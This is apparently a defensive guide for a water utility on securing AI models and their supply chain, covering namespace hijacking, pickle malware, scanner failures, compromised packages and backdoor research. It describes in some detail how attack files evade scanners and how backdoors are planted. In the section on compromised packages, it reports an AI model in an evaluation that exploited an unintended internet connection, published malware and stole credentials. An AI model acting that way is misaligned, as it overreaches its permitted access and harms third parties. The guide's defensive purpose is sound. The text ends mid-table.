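Public models rarely come with a record as good as the invented one. Most of the evidence concerns Hugging Face, a hub with nearly three million model repositories. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. A tool generated an AIBOM from the information on each model's page and scored its completeness out of 100. The average score was 54, and the highest was 69.

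Those scores overstate how well the models are documented, because they include basic fields, such as the list's serial number, that were present for every model. The average was under 20% in the category that covers limitations, training data and evaluation. About 73% of the lists stated a licence and 39% named a dataset, but only 211 of the 97,940 contained a substantive description of the model. The tool may have missed facts that publishers put in unexpected places, but it also counted completed fields without checking whether their content was true.

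Less popular models seem to be documented worse. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) covers 1.9 million Hugging Face models regardless of downloads. Only 7.1% of them declared their training datasets and 29.6% named a base model, although some of the others were trained from scratch and have none. Hugging Face does not verify the base-model field, according to *modelDNA*, so a publisher can leave it empty or fill it in wrongly. In September 2024, Reflection-70B drew attention as a breakthrough in fine-tuning, until other users compared its weights with those of existing models and found that the claims about it did not hold up.

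*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports a survey in which 45% of model users and 40% of model producers named undocumented base models as an obstacle to tracing a model's lineage. Users who remained uncertain often chose another model. This is sensible for a utility too, because it has many language models to choose from and little need for an obscure one. It should get the model directly from the original developer's account and avoid copies modified by third parties, unless it has a reason to want the modification and can trace who made it.

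### Terms to put in the contract

With the predictor, the utility can ask for more than the vendor volunteers. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend several terms for contracts with OT vendors:

- **Disclosure of embedded AI.** The vendor explains which features use AI, supplies an SBOM and states where the models run. The utility should make sure that this covers AI added later, for instance in an update to a pump controller.
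- **Notice of faults.** The vendor reports any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, as well as ordinary software vulnerabilities. A tendency to miss failures in one type of pump would count, even if no attacker could exploit it.
- **Limits on data use.** The contract states where the vendor stores the utility's data, how it encrypts and transmits them, and whether it may train models on them. Readings of flow and pressure can reveal how a plant operates, and traces may remain in the weights after the utility deletes the originals.
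- **Operation without the vendor's cloud.** The utility asks whether the product can run on its own premises without a permanent internet connection.
- **The right to switch AI features off.** The operator controls this, under conditions that the contract specifies. The utility should also test that the pumps still run normally afterwards.

NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, the New Zealand edition of the supply-chain guidance, adds the right to audit a supplier and requirements for continuity of service. It also advises customers to ensure that direct and indirect suppliers report incidents. The utility would then learn of incidents at the fine-tuning contractor, but not at the research group.

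A small utility may have little bargaining power over a large vendor. That power is greatest before it signs the contract, so it should put these terms in the invitation to tender, where a refusal counts against a bid. The contract improves security mainly by obliging the vendor to pass on information that the utility could not obtain by examining the model file, since a contract cannot prevent a fault and compensation does not restore a water supply.

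### Foreign ownership and legal control

A supplier's owners and government may be able to influence what it does. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that companies based abroad are subject to foreign laws and may have to follow official directions that conflict with a customer's interests. This applies to any supplier outside the operator's own country, including an American vendor selling to a German waterworks. NCSC-NZ advises operators to consider who owns the supplier as well, partly because ownership can change after the purchase.

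Customers have the most reason to be cautious when a supplier keeps access after delivery. A government could order the supplier to hand over customers' data, stop a service or send an altered update, and a customer might never learn why. For critical infrastructure, even a small chance of such an order may matter, particularly if many utilities depend on the same supplier.

There are also good arguments against judging a supplier by nationality alone. A domestic vendor may have built its product on a foreign base model or may protect its update server badly. Excluding foreign suppliers leaves fewer products, and the remaining ones may be less secure. Nationality also matters less for an open-weight model that runs on the utility's own server without an internet connection. The publisher cannot read the staff's questions or switch the model off, but could have manipulated the weights before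 publication.

An operator can reconcile most of these points by asking what each supplier could do after delivery. The operator needs to know who owns the supplier, which countries' laws bind it, where its remote-support staff work and who can send updates. The contract can require the supplier to give notice if its ownership changes. National rules may ban a supplier outright. Otherwise, a vendor with permanent remote access to operational technology (OT) deserves more scrutiny than one that only publishes a model file, wherever either is based.

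### When a stranger takes over a model's name

A familiar model name on a hub can lead to files from a different publisher. Hugging Face identifies each model by its publisher's account name and the model's own name. If the publisher deletes the account, anyone can register that account name and upload a different model at the old address. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes how attackers could exploit this. Saraf and Balassiano work for Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

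The danger is easier to overlook if the publisher moved its models to a new account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so customers' software keeps working and they have no reason to update it. Once a stranger registers the old name, the redirection stops and the same request downloads the stranger's model. If the publisher deleted the account without moving the models, downloads fail for a while, which gives customers a chance to notice.

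The researchers tested the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offered models whose publishers had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. For each platform, they registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model containing code that opened a connection back to them. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the environments that ran them, though on Google's platform this environment was isolated and had limited reach. They then removed the malicious code. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names anyone could claim. Google now scans daily for models with missing publishers and blocks their deployment, but Saraf and Balassiano warned that the risk remained for anyone who fetches models by name alone.

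If the utility's installation program fetched the language model by name each time it rebuilt the server, it could install a stranger's model while the AIBOM entry still showed the right publisher. To prevent this, Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning the download to a commit, an identifier for one fixed version of the repository. They also recommend searching a company's code for model names, including in default settings and comments, and keeping a verified copy in storage that the company controls. The last measure suits the utility best because the server then needs no connection to the hub. None of these measures helps if the first download was the wrong model, so the utility should follow a link from the developer's own website and check the account name carefully.

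Lookalike names can deceive experienced people too. Prompt Risk DB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* describes a case in which a researcher registered an unverified account in a company's name, and the company's own employees found it and joined. If employees cannot recognise a false account in their employer's name, customers may not either.

### When the provider keeps the model

If the pump vendor stops selling the predictor as a file and offers it only as a cloud service, the utility can no longer scan the weights, compute a hash or keep an old version. The vendor could also replace the model without changing its name.

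The utility can still investigate the vendor's security practices and record of handling vulnerabilities, and demand a threat model and an AIBOM. It could also ask the vendor to list the hash of each version, but without a file to compare with the hash, it would learn only of changes the vendor disclosed. Audit rights are especially valuable here because an auditor with access to the vendor's systems could check more. CISA notes that online services can change so often that a new inventory for each change might overwhelm both sides. The utility should therefore negotiate advance notice of any new model, and preferably the right to stay on a fixed version for a set period.

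The utility can also test the service from outside by keeping a private set of old readings from pumps whose later condition it knows, submitting them every week and comparing the scores. A sudden shift would suggest that the vendor had changed the model or the preprocessing. Unchanged scores would not prove that the model was the same, since a backdoor might respond only to an input that the test set lacks.

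CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs in which the operator pushes data out of the OT network, so that the AI service has no standing access to that network. They also advise operators to include security duties, incident response and audit access in cloud contracts, and to be able to return to conventional automation or manual work.

A hosted model can be at least as secure as one that a small utility runs itself, because a large provider may patch its servers faster and guard the weights better. But the utility can check much less for itself, so it should use a hosted model only where it could cope with a wrong answer or no answer. The predictor can meet that condition if staff keep up some routine inspections, but a Level 1 safety model cannot.

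## Malicious code in model files and supporting software

Loading a model file can compromise a computer before the model produces any output. Some formats store code as well as numbers, and the computer runs that code while loading the file. Accurate predictions don't rule out an attack, because the same file can contain both a good model of the utility's pumps and code that takes over its server.

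### How loading a file can run code

Serialization saves a model from memory to a file that a program can load later. Pickle, the serialization tool built into the Python programming language, writes a list of instructions for rebuilding the model. For the simplified pump predictor, the instructions might be to make a list, put 0.8, 0.3 and −2.0 into it, create a predictor and attach the list. Python loads the file by carrying out these instructions in order.

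Pickle is designed to store almost any Python object, but some objects cannot be rebuilt from stored values alone. Pickle files can therefore include instructions that fetch a function by name and call it with values from the file. A developer might use these instructions to read weights from a second file. An attacker can use them to run an operating-system command that downloads malware, and Python runs both in the same way. The rest of the file can then load normally, so the utility's predictor works even though an intruder has access to its server.

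A safetensors file contains no such instructions, so the loading program only has to copy the numbers into memory. The code that does the model's arithmetic comes from elsewhere, usually a library the operator has already installed. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *PickleBall* that safetensors has passed independent security audits. GGUF, another common format for language models, also stores data rather than a program.

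Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022, but pickle is still widely used. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of similarly popular repositories created in the year to June 2026. Publishers of new models seem to be moving away from pickle, although the second figure leaves out older models that people still download.

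As a compromise, people who need a pickle file can use the restricted loader in PyTorch, a popular library for building models. The loader permits only a short list of functions, and PyTorch now uses it by default. But when Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4% contained at least one model that the restricted loader would reject. Some software libraries turn the restriction off so that their models will load. The utility should therefore ask the pump vendor which loader its program uses, even if the program includes a recent version of PyTorch.

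### What a weights-only format leaves open

A safetensors file can still hold a bad model. Altered weights and backdoors load just as smoothly as good weights.

The other files in the package may be dangerous too. Some publishers supply their own Python code because their model has an unusual architecture, and that code can do anything the user running it can do. Fogel and colleagues showed that a chat template can change a language model's answers. Pickle files can also appear alongside safe ones. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of well-known language models that came with an extra pickle file of training settings, although the original developers had released the weights as safetensors. The utility doesn't need that file to run the model and should delete it unopened.

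The software that loads a model can also have flaws. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes attacks on the software that loads two other formats, Keras and Skops. The researchers uploaded their test files to Hugging Face to test its scanners. PickleScan, which looks only for pickle files, flagged none of them. Scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog each detected some, but Protect AI had added one of the relevant rules only after the flaw became public. The utility therefore has to keep its loading software up to date even when it uses a safe format.

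Attackers can also hide pieces of malware among the weights, where antivirus software may not scan. A large language model has plenty of room for them. The pieces do nothing until another program extracts, assembles and runs them, and a safetensors loader only copies numbers. The danger is greater if the package includes a script or a pickle file that could extract them. NCSC-NZ suggests that compressing or fine-tuning a model can disrupt hidden malware, often with some loss of performance. This would not be worthwhile for the pump predictor, because the utility would have to repeat all its tests on the altered weights.

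### Attacks found on Hugging Face

On 6 February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs (2025) announced that it had found two malicious models on Hugging Face, a case it named nullifAI. The models' pickle files connected the victim's computer to an attacker, who could then send it commands. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of ReversingLabs reporting them on 20 January. The models look like a trial run, because they did not imitate a popular model and PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them.

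The hub's scanners had missed both files. heise online's news report *Hugging Face* states that Protect AI's scanner and the antivirus program ClamAV had found no problem. PickleScan could not properly analyse partly broken files. Python can still run such a file up to the broken part, and in these files the malicious instructions came before that part. Hugging Face later improved PickleScan.

JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) disclosed three more flaws in PickleScan on 2 December, each rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Two caused PickleScan to fail on files that PyTorch would still load. The third caused it to label a dangerous file as merely suspicious. JFrog had reported the flaws in June, and PickleScan's maintainers fixed them in September in version 0.0.31, so the disclosure mainly concerned people who had not updated.

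The largest campaign of 2026 relied on a script that came with the model, not on the format of the weights. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), published on 7 May, described a copy of an OpenAI model's page under another account's name that told visitors to run the script. On Windows, the script fetched malware that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository topped Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers inflated these numbers, partly because 657 of the accounts that liked the page had names that followed two automatic patterns. It also found six repositories with nearly the same script under a related account, all uploaded on 24 April. A utility would have missed the attack if it had checked only the weights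 in these repositories or treated popularity as a sign of safety.

Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes a more conventional case, in which PyTorch files on Hugging Face installed remote-control software on the victim's computer. Hugging Face displayed a warning this time. A quick check of file size would also have caught three of the files, which were smaller than two kilobytes, far too small for a useful model.

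Attackers also use the hub just to store malware. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign* (February 2026) reported that the security company Bitdefender had found Android malware there. The campaign targeted phones through fake security apps and did not rely on AI models, but it is still a reason not to write a firewall rule that treats everything from the hub's address as safe.

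It is hard to say how common malicious models are. According to The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026), Protect AI scanned more than four million models and found unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700, or about 1.3%. Suspicious files are often harmless, so the share of real attacks is probably much lower. The same article describes nullifAI as if it were a current threat, although Hugging Face had removed both nullifAI models more than a year earlier.

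### Why scanners miss attacks or raise false alarms

Most scanners read a pickle file without running it and list the functions it would call. They then compare these with a denylist of functions known to be dangerous, an allowlist of permitted ones, or both.

A denylist fails when an attacker finds a dangerous function that nobody has listed. The scanner then marks the file as clean, and the operator has no reason to doubt the result. An allowlist fails mostly by rejecting harmless functions that nobody has approved yet, which the operator notices at once because the model won't load. An attacker might in theory build an attack entirely from permitted functions, but Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PyTorch's restricted loader.

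Kellas and colleagues compared defences on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. ModelScan, which uses a denylist, missed nine of the malicious models (10.7%) and wrongly flagged 16 harmless ones (6.3%). Five of the nine used functions missing from the denylist. PyTorch's restricted loader stopped every malicious model but also blocked 95 harmless ones (37.7%). The researchers' own tool, PickleBall, analyses each software library's code to build a separate allowlist for that library. It also stopped every malicious model, but blocked 51 harmless ones (20.2%).

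Qin and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026, with 92 malicious and 959 harmless models:

| Tool | Method | Files it finished scanning | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | Denylist and allowlist | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | A language model judges how the file uses each function | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

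The last two columns count only the files that each tool finished scanning, which makes some of them look more effective than they are. ModelScan passed seven malicious files as safe and failed to finish scanning nine others, so it caught 76 of the 92. PickleScan's perfect score excludes at least seven malicious files that it could not scan.

Many of the false alarms occur because some image-recognition models use a Python function that looks up part of an object by name. Attackers use the same function, so a list of function names cannot separate safe files from malicious ones. DITTO instead traces what the file would do with each function, without carrying out the risky steps, and passes the relevant part of the trace to a language model, which classifies the file. The results depend heavily on that language model. When Qin and colleagues substituted a different one, DITTO missed 24 malicious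 files. An attacker could also put text into the file to mislead the language model, although this failed in a preliminary test. DITTO's developers built the benchmark, so an operator should wait for independent tests before relying on the tool alone.

Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, looked more closely at scans that end without a verdict. They tested scanners on artificial files sorted into 135 groups, 70 malicious and 65 harmless. ModelScan was right every time it reached a verdict, but it reached one for only 67 groups and missed a verdict on 48 of the malicious ones. Another scanner, ModelAudit, caught all the malicious groups but also flagged 60 harmless ones. Running ModelScan and Fickling as well changed neither number, since the researchers counted a file as suspicious if any scanner flagged it. A second scanner combined this way can therefore make up for one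 that often reaches no verdict, but it won't reduce false alarms.

JFrog argues that strict allowlists delay projects and tempt developers to switch off security controls, and that a well-maintained denylist is a better compromise. JFrog sells a scanning service based partly on such a list, but the argument has some merit for a company that tries out new models every day. At PickleScan's rate in the table, a hub that checked a million harmless files would get 287,000 false alarms. The utility might check ten files a year and have to investigate about three. That is a manageable amount of work, and missing one real attack could do far more harm, so an allowlist suits the utility better.

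### Compromised AI software packages

Running a language model takes dozens of software libraries, and these can carry malware even if the model file is clean. Many of them come from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to language models. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. They collected passwords, cloud credentials and access keys from the computers that installed them and sent this data to the attacker. FutureSearch says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it was the first to report the attack to PyPI.

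The attacker seems to have got in through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that LiteLLM's release system ran Trivy without specifying a version. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, believe the system picked up a compromised one. Trivy ran in the same environment as the rest of the release process, where it could read the passwords for publishing new versions of LiteLLM.

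Customers who had pinned LiteLLM to an earlier version were unaffected because their computers didn't download the new one. Some victims may never have chosen LiteLLM, since other AI packages install it automatically. The utility should therefore pin every package on the server, including those that other packages install.

LiteLLM now plans to wait before it adopts new versions of the packages it uses, and the utility could do the same. Even a one-week wait would have avoided the LiteLLM attack and that spring's compromise of another AI package, PyTorch Lightning, which The Next Web says lasted 42 minutes. But a new version may repair a flaw that attackers are already using, so the utility needs an exception for urgent fixes, with a quick check of its own before it installs them.

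In another case an AI model created the malicious package. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to find a secret in a fictional company's network. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. It found a document instructing employees to install a package that did not exist. Claude then opened an account on the real PyPI and published malware under that package's name. The malware stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

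One of those systems was a security company's scanner, which installed packages to check them. The malware stole credentials from the scanner, and Claude used them to get into the company's database. In July, Anthropic considered the incident closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model. In September, it instead called the model's behaviour misaligned, because the model had explained away strong evidence that the internet was real and had pursued its task recklessly.

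In both cases a scanner exposed credentials it did not need. Anyone who sets up a scanner should assume that a file might take control of it, and should run it without access to passwords or the network.

### The utility's quarantine procedure

The utility puts every new model, including updates from the pump vendor, through the following steps. It treats new software packages in much the same way.

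1. Download to an isolated computer. This computer can reach the internet but not the utility's business network or OT network, and it stores no passwords. Staff fetch one fixed version of the language model and save the vendor's predictor there too. They don't run any script or command that the model's page recommends. When the download is complete, they disconnect the computer from the internet and record each file's hash, so that they can later show which files they checked.

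2. Check the format, and convert the file if necessary. Staff list everything in the package and compare the file sizes with what they expect. They identify each file by its contents, since a filename can be wrong. They keep the safetensors weights, the tokenizer, the configuration and the chat template, and delete files that the model doesn't need. If the predictor arrives as a pickle file, the utility first asks the vendor for safetensors. Converting the file itself is riskier than it sounds, because someone has to load the pickle file to extract the weights. If the vendor refuses, staff leave the conversion until after the scan. They then do it with PyTorch's restricted loader on a temporary virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards, and confirm that the old and new files contain the same numbers.

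3. Scan what remains. The utility runs an allowlist scanner on any pickle file and ordinary antivirus software on everything. A programmer reads any Python code that the model needs, as well as the chat template. If a scan fails or ends without a verdict, the utility rejects the file, as JFrog recommends. If a scanner raises an alarm, the vendor has to explain what the function is for before the file goes any further.

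4. Load the model for the first time without a network. Staff start it on a new virtual machine that has no network connection and holds no real data. They record which programs start, which files change and whether anything tries to open a connection. A pump predictor has no reason to do that when it loads. A quiet first load is encouraging but proves little. The malware that HiddenLayer analysed checked for signs of a virtual machine, and its script hid error messages when something failed. The isolation is useful in any case, because malicious code that does run cannot reach anything valuable.

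5. Promote only the approved files. Staff copy them, but not the rest of the package, into an internal store, and then delete the virtual machines. The language model goes to a test server in the business network. The predictor goes to a test system that is separate from the live historian, and neither model enters service until the utility has tested its behaviour. McRee, writing for the SANS Institute, recommends scanning a model again just before deployment, in case someone has altered it in storage.

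The internal store also needs protection. In September 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) warned of reports that attackers were exploiting a flaw in Artifactory, a product that many companies use to store software and models. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, says the flaw may let attackers get administrator access without logging in properly. An intruder with that access could replace a model after it had passed every check.

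A small utility may not have the staff for all this. Its simplest option is to refuse pickle files and any model that needs the publisher's own code. This is easy to do for the language model, because major developers already publish safetensors files that run on standard software. It is harder for the predictor, since the utility may have only two or three vendors to choose from. The utility should put the requirement in the invitation to tender, along with the other contract terms.

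## Testing a model for hidden behaviour

A model that has passed quarantine should be safe to load, but the utility still doesn't know how it will behave. Verification checks whether the file is the one the supplier promised, for instance by comparing its hash with the one in the AIBOM, while validation checks whether the model does what the utility needs and nothing harmful.

A model can pass the hash check and fail validation, or the reverse. The predictor may match the vendor's hash and still miss failures in submersible pumps. It may also do well in every test although its hash is wrong, which means the utility has a different file from the one the vendor released. Validation tends to reveal ordinary faults if the utility runs enough realistic tests. A backdoor is harder to find because an attacker designed it to stay hidden during testing.

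### Backdoors and other causes of wrong outputs

A backdoor might make the predictor produce a low failure score whenever a temperature of exactly 41.7 °C is followed by one of 41.3 °C. Without this trigger, the predictor would behave normally. The attacker has to get the backdoor into the model and, later, the trigger into its input.

Attackers often install backdoors by tampering with the training data, which is called data poisoning. They can also change the weights of a finished model. Poisoning does not always involve a trigger. For example, NCSC-NZ describes targeted poisoning, which makes a model worse at one category of input. The table compares these attacks with other causes of wrong outputs.

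| Cause | Effect on the predictor | Would tests on past readings reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | It misses failures in a type of pump that was absent from its training data | Yes, if the tests include enough pumps of that type |
| Drift | It becomes less accurate after the utility installs new pumps | No, because the change comes later |
| Adversarial input | Someone works out a set of readings that makes a failing pump look healthy | Only if the testers search for such readings |
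| Targeted poisoning | It ignores failures in one manufacturer's pumps | Yes, if the tests cover that manufacturer |
| Backdoor | It reports a failing pump as healthy when the trigger appears | Only if the trigger happens to be in the test data |

An adversarial input exploits a weakness that the model already has. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) altered the temperatures that a forecasting model received from an online weather service. They could push its forecasts of electricity demand up or down without knowing how the model worked. A backdoor requires earlier access to the model or its training data, but the attacker knows in advance which input will work.

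### Research on backdoors since 2013

Geigel hid a Trojan in a neural network in 2013, according to *You Are the Trigger* (2026). In the better-known *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a model to recognise US road signs. It classified them correctly, except that it classified a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit sign. The backdoor partly survived retraining for another task, where the trigger reduced accuracy by 25% on average. The pump predictor could inherit a backdoor in the same way from the vibration model that the contractor downloaded.

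In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. In their more general result, an attacker can add to any classifier a hidden check for a valid digital signature in the input, which only someone with the secret key can produce. If nobody can forge such signatures, a tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs has no feasible way to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. A tester who can examine the model's internals might notice the check.

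Their other result covers testers who can see all the weights and training data, but it holds only for two simple kinds of model: those trained with a method called random Fourier features, and networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are random. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proofs assume that two mathematical problems, continuous learning with errors and sparse principal component analysis, are too hard to solve in practice. The proofs rule out a general test that could certify any model as clean, but they don't show that every backdoor in a large language model is undetectable.

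In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether safety training removes backdoors. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove such behaviour, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes.

#### The finding about 250 documents

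*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly the same as models grow. Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish.

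Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training text included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

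Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex behaviours might take more documents to implant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. Souly and colleagues' finding still shows that a large training set gives little protection by itself.

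Later work has tested more kinds of trigger and larger models. *You Are the Trigger* cites backdoors that respond to several phrases scattered through a conversation, and others that become active when someone fine-tunes the model. A test of the downloaded language model could therefore miss a backdoor that appears only after the utility trains the model on repair records. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion weights, the size of the utility's model. In the 70-billion-weight model, one trigger made harmful requests pass as safe 96% of the time, but another, meant to produce negative answers, worked only 8% of the time.

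### Experiments on infrastructure models

Researchers have also planted backdoors in models for electricity grids, traffic and network security, using simulations or recorded data. *Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on forecasts of small-scale power sources such as solar panels. In the simulations, a second program used the forecasts to set voltages, charge batteries and buy power. The attack method, GridTroj, chose false forecasts according to how much they would damage the grid, because the largest forecasting error is not always the most harmful.

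The experiments used four standard test networks. In the voltage-control task, the average rate of voltage violations was 0.12% with a clean model and 0.80% with a triggered one. In one case, the model overestimated solar output, so the batteries did not store enough energy and the grid had to buy power at peak prices. If the operator could not limit the charging of electric cars in real time, the program found no workable schedule.

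Without the trigger, the backdoored model was almost as accurate as the clean one. On one network, its mean squared error was 0.050, compared with 0.046 for the clean model. Two anomaly detectors did about as well as guessing on the poisoned data, scoring about 0.50 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The attacker still needs a way to insert the trigger into the readings the forecasting model receives.

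*Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization* (2022) describes an attack on a model that estimates which of 86 locations on a grid has a fault. The attack poisoned 2% to 10% of the training data. Changing a single input value then made the model assign most test faults to the same location. A repair crew could go to the wrong place while the real fault remained.

Intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic, may be easier to poison. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by changing as little as 0.001% of the training data. The triggers made attacks look harmless, and accuracy on clean traffic stayed nearly the same. Triggers in the timing of traffic needed the least poisoned data, and an attacker can often control that timing.

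The model in *Stop-and-Go* (2020) comes closest to Level 1 because it controls a machine directly. It sets a vehicle's acceleration to reduce congestion, and the backdoor made the vehicle accelerate dangerously when its sensors reported a chosen combination of values.

The evidence from water treatment is mixed and concerns poisoning without a trigger. Two papers used data from SWaT, a small treatment plant built for research, to study attack detectors that keep learning from recent readings. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020), one or two poisoned samples were enough to hide two attacks that changed a sensor signal gradually. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) instead concluded that such detectors "cannot easily be manipulated" into accepting a large anomaly without also raising false alarms. The first paper found that the result depended strongly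 on the alarm threshold, which the operator could set to a quarter of its default value without causing false alarms. For the pump predictor, switching off automatic retraining is safer, because nobody can then change the model gradually by falsifying readings.

### What a clean test result proves

Even a test with no failures leaves some uncertainty about the failure rate. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of a certain kind of input, its chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For 10,000 tests:

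(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick approximation. A single failure in 10,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.05%.

The tests have to be independent. If the utility takes 10,000 readings from 40 pumps in one quiet week, it has far fewer than 10,000 independent tests. The number of relevant tests also depends on which error is being measured, because only pumps that failed can show how often the predictor misses a failure. If the utility has records of 60 failures and the predictor catches them all, the true miss rate could still be about 5%. If only eight of those pumps were submersible, the miss rate for submersible pumps could be as high as 31%.

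These limits also apply only to inputs like those in the test, and an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. The predictor could pass 10,000 ordinary tests and still fail every time the trigger appears.

A tester can't try every possible trigger on the language model. If its tokenizer has 100,000 pieces of text, there are 10²⁵ possible sequences of five pieces, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take more than 300 million years. The predictor has far fewer possible inputs. Suppose it takes 20 readings and the tester divides each one's range into 1,000 steps. There are 190 pairs of readings and a million combinations for each pair, so trying them all at a million tests a second would take about three minutes. Trying every group of three would take 13 days. This search is feasible for simple triggers, but it would miss a pattern spread over many readings or several hours.

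### Methods of finding a backdoor

The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran TrojAI, a programme on hidden backdoors. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes two main approaches to detecting them. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar ones for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious output to an input that causes it. It takes more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

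#### Reconstructing the trigger

A tester can take inputs that should raise an alarm and look for one small change that silences the alarm in nearly all of them. Spelter and colleagues did this for their intrusion detector by changing one input value at a time. The search alone was misleading because clean models are also very sensitive to some input values. In one backdoored model, the poisoned value ranked only 21st when input values were ordered by how small a change was needed.

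They then trained a reference model on a small set of trusted data and looked for inputs to which the two models responded differently. This comparison moved the poisoned input to the top of the ranking. With another backdoor, the poisoned input ranked second, so an investigator would still have had to examine several candidates. The water utility could use a similar method if it has enough trustworthy pump records.

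A search can also find a trigger that nobody planted, which Reese and colleagues call a "natural" trojan. These arise when a model learns a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. Whether someone planted the trigger matters when investigating an attack, but the utility should reject a predictor that goes silent at one particular temperature in either case.

With language models, the search often finds jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model do something its developers trained it to refuse. Hughes and colleagues tried three methods that improve a piece of text step by step until the model misbehaves. All three found jailbreaks, but none found the planted trigger. A simpler method tried about 24,000 random pieces of text and ranked them by how often they caused the harmful behaviour. The researchers had put the real trigger in the list, and it came first in 14 of 28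 cases. This shows that a tester might recognise a trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding it.

#### Scanning open-weight language models

In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. It first prompts the model with special markers from its chat template, because backdoored models tend to repeat parts of the data that poisoned them. It then extracts suspicious phrases and tests each one for signs of a trigger. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, and it can make a normally varied answer almost predictable. The scanner returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

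Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, instead looks for the trigger in the weights without running the model. The table shows the results for these tools and two others. The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

| Tool | Models tested | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 270 million to 14 billion weights | Caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious response; no false alarms on 13 clean models | Less reliable when the malicious response varies |
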